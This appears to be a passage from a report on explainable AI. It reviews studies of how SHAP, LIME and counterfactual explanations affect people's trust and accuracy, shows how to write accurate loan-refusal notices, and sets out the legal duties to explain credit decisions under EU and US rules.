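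### What people say about trust

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The paper describes this correlation as moderate in its abstract and weak in its results section. Weak seems more accurate, since the correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the result provides little evidence about whether people relied on the systems more.

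How researchers ask about trust can also affect the answer. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, cardiologists were asked directly about the effect of a report based on SHAP, and 11 of 12 agreed that it increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, clinicians rated a system's output with and without an explanation, and their ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly. Comparing ratings in this way is a stricter test, because people who have just read an explanation may agree out of politeness that it helped.

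### The weight of advice

When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure how far advice moves it:

$\text{weight of advice} = \dfrac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$

Suppose a loan officer first rates an applicant's risk at 40, then sees the model's score of 70 and changes the rating to 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40)/(70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the model, and 1 means the officer adopted its score. The weight is undefined if the first rating equals the model's score. An average weight of 0.5 across officers could mean that every officer moved halfway or that half of them adopted the score and the rest ignored it.

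Moving towards the advice can make a rating less accurate. If the best rating for this applicant was 45, the officer's error grew from 5 points to 10.

Hur and colleagues used this measure in a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. In the trial, 63 clinicians who order blood products before operations made decisions about six patient descriptions, before and after seeing a model's advice. The average weight of advice was 0.50 when the clinicians saw only the model's result, 0.61 when they also saw a SHAP plot, and 0.73 when a clinical explanation accompanied the plot. Adding the clinical explanation raised the average about as much as adding the plot did. Reported trust and satisfaction rose in the same order. The explanations made the advice more persuasive, which is good only where the advice was better than the clinician's first estimate.

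In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) also found that a clinical system's advice influenced healthcare workers more when it came with an explanation.

However, explanations do not always have this effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. In some cases they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple display of which features mattered. The AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. A company that asked users only for their opinions could therefore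 choose an explanation that has no effect on what they do.

### Eight versions of SHAP in a risk-review task

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice between versions of Shapley values matters to the people who read them. In 3,735 reviews, 37 participants decided whether a case was a risk. The cases came from five datasets, two about credit and one each about income, health in pregnancy and card fraud. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, though about half the group rated their knowledge of machine learning as high.

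For each case, participants saw the model's score and the case's data. Most reviews also included an explanation, which consisted of a bar chart of the four features with the most credit and a few short sentences, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The control reviews had no explanation. The credits came from one of the eight versions compared earlier, and the layout was always the same. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence in the decision as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

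The team reported the effects as odds ratios, adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, if people were strongly confident in 40% of reviews without an explanation, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the odds to 1.05, or about 51% of reviews.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
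| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Search counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

The figures for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, while those for clarity are relative to the average explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy. The conditional, search counterfactual and mean baseline versions raised confidence most. Explanations did not reliably speed up reviews, and the typical review took 16% longer with the zero baseline.

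However, the accuracy figures are imprecise. For the joint-marginal version, the standard error implies a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.7. If people would get 80% of cases right without an explanation, that range means they would get between 76% and 87% right with one. The study is good evidence against a large improvement, but it could have missed a modest one.

The researchers describe the rise in confidence as a serious risk of automation bias. Their concern is reasonable, because an analyst who feels surer is less likely to ask for a second opinion. But they do not report how often people followed the model when it was wrong, which would show automation bias directly.

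Scores on the deletion and insertion tests described in the previous section did not predict which explanations people found clear. The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the lowest rating for clarity. The filtered conditional version had the best insertion score and concentrated credit on the fewest features, but people found it confusing too. In general, people were less confident when explanations concentrated credit on a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

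Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest. But it ignores every link between features, so it often runs the model on descriptions of people who could not exist. An organisation that chose a version for its clarity would still have to check whether the credits were accurate enough for its purpose.

### Accuracy across many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between right and wrong answers. People given a model's prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Much of that gain could come from the prediction itself, since people given both did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the prediction alone.

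If people's accuracy typically varied by 15 percentage points, the first difference would be about 8 points and the second a little over 1 point. Even the second may be too high, because studies with a high risk of bias, for example from how they assigned people to groups, had an average gain of 0.28. Studies with a low risk had a gain of 0.05, which could be due to chance. Haag also found no significant difference between attributions, similar examples, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the result.

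*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons that shows the same pattern. The surgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a map of the pixels that mattered to the prediction. The last gain was not significant. The surgeons worked through the conditions one after another, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

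*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. This is consistent with Haag's results, because people can improve with a model's help and still do worse than the model alone, as the loan officer did. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, perhaps because they were better at recognising which outputs to reject.

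### When the model is wrong

Explanations should be most valuable when they reveal that a model has made a mistake. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted parts of the patient's chest X-ray.

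| What the clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered only about two of the lost points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which was evidence that something was wrong. The students in the husky experiment noticed the snow in LIME's explanations, but they were asked to judge the classifier, while these clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

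In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), physicians in a simulation looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, apparently noticing that something was odd. But they did not look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, and how much attention they gave an explanation was unrelated to how useful they said it was.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study, published in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and people without medical training looked at images of skin. The study's results suggest that adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation sometimes does more harm than good, possibly because people find the mere presence of an explanation persuasive.

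### Experts who misread the charts

People who build models can have trouble with explanations too. In the 2020 study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset of census records, a model that predicted income, and a tool for explaining the model. Five used SHAP, and six used a readable model that shows a separate graph for each feature. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions that should have led participants to find them.

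| Planted fault | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |

The participants had a printed tutorial, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. The 197 data scientists in a follow-up survey tended to favour releasing the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them explanations altered to make no sense. This tendency was weaker among more experienced data scientists.

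Knowing more about machine learning can make people more careful. Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, watched analysts use explanation plots to make decisions about business processes. Those with experience in machine learning understood the plots more easily but were more reluctant to act on them, because the plots mainly showed correlations rather than causes. Analysts without that experience found it easier to decide, which is worrying because the people most willing to act on a plot may be those who understand it least.

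Most of the faults in the census data were also visible without an explanation of the model. Counting the values in each column would have revealed the three names for federal employees and the unusual number of high earners aged 38.

### Explaining the training data to people

Pre hoc explanations can also go to the people who use a system. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) describes a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask about AI, drawn from interviews with 20 designers about 16 applications. Training data is one of the bank's nine categories. LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT do not provide answers to questions of this kind, such as who is in the data.

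For the loan model, an officer could learn from a description of the data that only 15 of the 1,000 past applicants had a missed payment and a short time in the job but no high debt. The officer would then have a reason to look harder at the next such applicant's score, and a list of credits would not provide that warning.

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) first found out what people wanted to know about training data, then showed them descriptions of this kind for the data behind four systems. The descriptions influenced how trustworthy people thought a system was and helped them judge whether it was fair. A good description of bad data should make people trust the system less, so higher trust would be the wrong goal.

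In a larger experiment from 2023, Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar showed 430 people a prototype classifier and varied how well its training data appeared to be labelled. Good labelling made the data seem more credible, which raised trust in the system unless its answers showed racial bias. This suggests that a favourable description does not stop people from noticing bad results.

Descriptions of data can also help model builders. In 2021, Karen Boyd asked 23 participants to think aloud while using a dataset with deliberate ethical problems, and gave 11 of them a datasheet describing the data. This group mentioned the problems earlier and more often. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample was small. However, the study measured whether participants noticed problems, rather than asking whether they liked the datasheet.

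*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison between explanations of data and explanations of a model. In a quantitative study with 70 healthcare experts and a qualitative one with 30, participants tried to improve a model that predicts diabetes by changing its training data. Some saw explanations of the data, some saw explanations of the model's overall behaviour, and some saw both. Explanations of the model alone did not give the experts enough guidance on what to change. Explanations of the data helped them understand how the system had changed afterwards, and the combination worked best. This fits the earlier point that data and model explanations are most useful together, at least for people who can change the data.

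There is much less evidence on pre hoc explanation than on attributions. None of these four studies measured whether people followed a model when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, and there is no counterpart to Haag's meta-analysis. In medicine, too, *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 evaluations with people, mostly small studies of post hoc methods. Researchers could help fill this gap by repeating the experiment that Jabbour and colleagues ran, but telling some clinicians which patients were missing from the training data instead of showing them highlighted X-rays.

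### What organisations use explanations for

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Most of the explanations in use were for engineers debugging models, not the people the models affected. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), another study of industry practice, describes the general aim as aligning a user's expectations of a system with its actual behaviour, which can help the user work with the system or find its faults.

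In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) added KernelSHAP explanations to a model that helps BMW staff handle goodwill requests, which ask the company to contribute to the cost of labour and parts for a repair. The team surveyed 23 people, including 11 who use the model's suggestions. The median answer was "agree" to the statements that the explanation had increased their trust, that they would follow the suggestion because of it, and that it would help them finish faster. Staff preferred explanations in words to charts, even though the words ranked the features without giving the size of their effects.

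The survey had no comparison group, and nobody timed the work, so the answer about speed is an expectation. Haas and colleagues also note that involving staff in the design may have improved their attitude to the system. They warn that higher trust could lead to over-reliance and suggest monitoring whether assessors accept or reject suggestions too uniformly. This check would be useful for any organisation, since it needs only records of the model's suggestions and the person's decisions. To detect over-reliance properly, the organisation would also have to review a sample of cases to find which suggestions were wrong.

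A hospital project, *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, tracked whether nurses used SHAP explanations of their work schedules. After an hour of training, 82 of 156 nurses looked at the explanations regularly. Those who looked more often were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The nurses' comments suggested that the explanations also reduced conflict over the schedules. The project did not test whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly.

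## Choosing a method and giving reasons to the person affected

A developer fixing a model, an auditor and a refused applicant usually want to know different things, so it is best to write down the question before checking what access and computing time each suitable method needs.

| Question | Methods | Data needed | Access to the model | Computing cost | Suitable readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
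| Is the data fit for this use? | Counts, plots, checks on recording times, datasheets | The records, and people who know their history | None | Low | Developers, auditors |
| What could the model have learned? | Correlations, prototypes and criticisms, written descriptions | Training data | None | Low for tables, higher for text and images | Developers, auditors |
| Which concepts does it use? | TCAV for concepts the user can name; ACE, CRAFT or a sparse autoencoder to look for others | Example inputs | Internal activity, plus gradients for TCAV | Moderate for TCAV, high for training an autoencoder | Researchers, subject experts |
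| How does it behave overall? | A small student model | Inputs like those the model meets in use | Outputs | One run per input, plus training | Auditors, managers |
| Why this score? | LIME, KernelSHAP | The case, and a baseline or a definition of "switched off" | Outputs | Hundreds or thousands of runs per case | Developers, trained analysts |
| Why this score, for a decision-tree model? | TreeSHAP | The case, sometimes background data | The trees | Low | Developers, trained analysts |
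| Why this score, for a neural network? | DeepLIFT | The case and one or more references | The whole network | One backward pass per reference | Developers, scientists |
| What would change the decision? | Counterfactual search | The case, and a list of features that can change | Outputs | Low for one or two changes, high for large combinations | The person affected |

### Using the data to choose the settings

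Findings from data exploration often determine how to run the later methods. For example, the probation column, Z, always equals J (job under a year). The simplest response is to drop Z before training, so that nobody has to decide how to divide credit between the two.

If a model with both columns is already in use, the right version of SHAP depends on who the explanation is for. A developer needs the marginal version, which gives all 14 points to J, the column the program reads.

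When explaining a decision to an applicant, it is safer to treat J and Z as one feature and always change them together, because a trained network might behave oddly for someone with a new job and no probation. The pair then gets 14 points whichever column the model uses.

M (missed payment) and D (high debt) are linked. Only 100 of the 1,000 past applicants have just one of them, so any single score for M's contribution is likely to be ambiguous. A developer can remove the ambiguity by running the model on all four combinations of M and D, which takes seconds.

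Data exploration can also rule out a baseline. In the pneumonia records, 91% of the heart rates were the placeholder 0. If the measured rates averaged 130, the whole column would average about 12 beats per minute. SHAP with a mean baseline would then compare every patient with a heart rate too low to survive, so real records are a better baseline here.

The lender needs to fix some problems before it explains anything to applicants. If it discovers that its model uses the number of reminder letters, for example, it needs to remove that column and retrain the model.

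### Finding what would change the decision

To find a counterfactual explanation, the user makes small changes to the input, runs the model on each, and keeps the smallest change that reverses the decision. For the refused applicant, who has M, D and J, these are the results of changing one or two features:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Over a year in the job | 50 | refuse |
| No missed payment | 70 | refuse |
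| No high debt | 70 | refuse |
| No missed payment, over a year in the job | 50 | refuse |
| No high debt, over a year in the job | 50 | refuse |
| No missed payment, no high debt | 30 | approve |

Of the 250 past applicants the model refuses, 100 needed only one of two changes to be approved and 150 needed both. Nobody needed a longer time in the job. SHAP gives J 20 points with one baseline and 14 with another, and a reader couldn't learn this from either number.

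With 20 yes/no features, testing every single change and every pair takes 210 runs. Adding every group of three brings the total to 1,350.

A change that would alter the model's decision can still be useless to the applicant. Nobody can become younger or undo a missed payment, so whoever generates the explanation has to specify which features can change and in which direction. If the model uses exact amounts, slightly less debt or slightly more income might each be enough, and the lender should mention the options that are realistic for the applicant.

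### Two notices to the refused applicant

A lender could turn the SHAP credits into this notice:

> We refused your application because your risk score was too high. Three factors contributed equally: a missed payment, your level of debt and your short time in your current job. Improving any of these could help you in future.

The first two sentences accurately report the SHAP values computed against a baseline applicant who has none of the three features. But the applicant could reasonably wait until the job has lasted a year and apply again, only to get a second refusal with a score of 50. Paying off the debt alone would not help either. A notice based on LIME would be even worse, because LIME puts the job first, with a weight of 1/3.

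An accurate notice starts from the counterfactual results:

> We used a computer model to decide on your application, and refused it because you have missed a payment and have high debt. Either one alone is enough for a refusal, but we would have approved your application if you had neither. Being in your job for under a year also raised your risk score, but did not affect the decision. If any of this information is wrong, please tell us. You can also give us your side and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

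A real notice should also give the date of the missed payment, the amount of debt that counts as high, and how long the lender considers a missed payment. Suppose the lender ignores missed payments after two years, and this one was 16 months ago. The applicant then has eight months to bring the debt down, and there is no point in applying sooner.

The notice states what the lender would have done. It isn't a promise about a future application, because the lender may change its model before the applicant returns. The lender can check the notice before sending it by running the model four times: without M, without D, without both, and without J. For a larger model, software could run the same kind of check on every notice.

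### What the law requires in December 2026

| Duty | Status | Is SHAP or LIME output enough? | Does it call for pre hoc work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | In force | Probably not by itself | A little, to trace the personal data used |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | No | Yes, this is its main subject |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | It can be part of the answer | Partly, to describe the data |
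| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Unclear | Not by itself | Not directly |
| US Regulation B | In force | It can help choose the reasons | Not directly |

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The leading case on credit scores is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. It argued that trade secrecy protected the remaining information about the assessment.

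The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that this means a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Even when the model is complex, the explanation must enable the person to understand which of their data the company used and to contest the decision.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave the woman for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficient explanation. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result. The accurate loan notice contains such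 a statement.

The Court did not discuss SHAP or LIME, but its reasoning suggests that neither is enough alone. SHAP credits of 20, 20 and 20 amount to another claim of equal weighting, and they don't show what would have changed the result. LIME's coefficients describe a student model, not the procedure the lender applied. Either method could still help the lender prepare an explanation, provided someone checks it against the model.

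A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The loan notice would reveal little of commercial value.

This right covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that credit scoring counts as an automated decision even if another company makes the final decision, provided that company "draws strongly" on the score.

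People also have a right to see their personal data and check that it is correct. A lender can answer these requests more easily if it recorded the source of each data column before training the model.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by specific EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

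Many existing systems may be exempt for longer. The Act applies to a system that was on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Article 10 is the duty that most clearly calls for pre hoc work. Under the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, developers must consider where the data came from, what it is supposed to measure, whether there is enough of it, and what gaps or biases it has. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. For the loan model, this would include asking whether records of people whom staff approved in the past can represent everyone who applies. SHAP and LIME cannot answer that, because they explain what a model does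 with the records it is given.

The amendments also moved the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias into a new Article 4a, which already applies. Developers may use data on ethnicity, for example, if no other data would work and they follow strict rules on access and deletion. In pre hoc work, a lender needs such data to check whether a column stands in for ethnicity the way Z stands in for J.

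Under Article 13, organisations that use a developer's system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions should include relevant information about the training data where appropriate. A SHAP chart could help a loan officer interpret a score, but the instructions would also need to explain the baseline and warn that the credits assigned to features don't show what would reverse a decision.

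The current text of Article 86 of the AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. This right can apply when a person makes the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant refused a loan by a fully automated system would therefore normally rely on the GDPR.

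It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amendments do not explicitly postpone it, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date remained August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems also appears to cover the organisations that use them. A lender could therefore argue that it has no duty under Article 86 yet. Because the amending regulation does not settle this, a cautious lender would answer requests anyway.

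A SHAP chart alone would not satisfy Article 86, because it explains the score but not how a loan officer used it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The misleading loan notice would fail that standard because it gives the applicant the wrong idea of what mattered.

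### US rules on credit refusals

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can include these reasons in the refusal notice or tell applicants that they may ask for them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who only just passed, or compared with all applicants. Regulators wrote this for scorecards that give each factor its own points, but a lender can make similar comparisons with SHAP by choosing a matching baseline.

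| Baseline | M | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past applicants who only just passed (score 30) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All past applicants | 15 | 15 | 14 |

The first comparison gives the two reasons that mattered. With the second, a lender listing its top three reasons would include the job. The commentary does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice naming only "missed payment" and "high debt" could be enough in the US. But the applicant would not know that fixing only one of these problems would not help.

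In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It warned in a footnote that post hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In a later circular, 2023-03, the bureau told lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample forms if it was not the real one.

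Both circulars are now withdrawn. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first among the documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars (2025) list the second among the 67 documents affected. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of these documents in its withdrawal notice. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons, but lenders no longer have the regulator's guidance on complex models.

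### What bank supervisors might accept

Supervisors want to know whether a bank understands and controls its models, which is a broader question than applicants ask. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as how far someone can explain a model's output to a human. It describes the limited explainability of complex models as a significant problem for banks and regulators, especially when banks use the models for critical work.

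The paper also suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. These suggestions are the researchers' own views and create no legal duty. Even if a supervisor accepted such a model, the bank would still owe each refused applicant the reasons that the GDPR or Regulation B requires. Before choosing the model, a bank should try writing accurate notices for a sample of refusals and check each notice by running the model.
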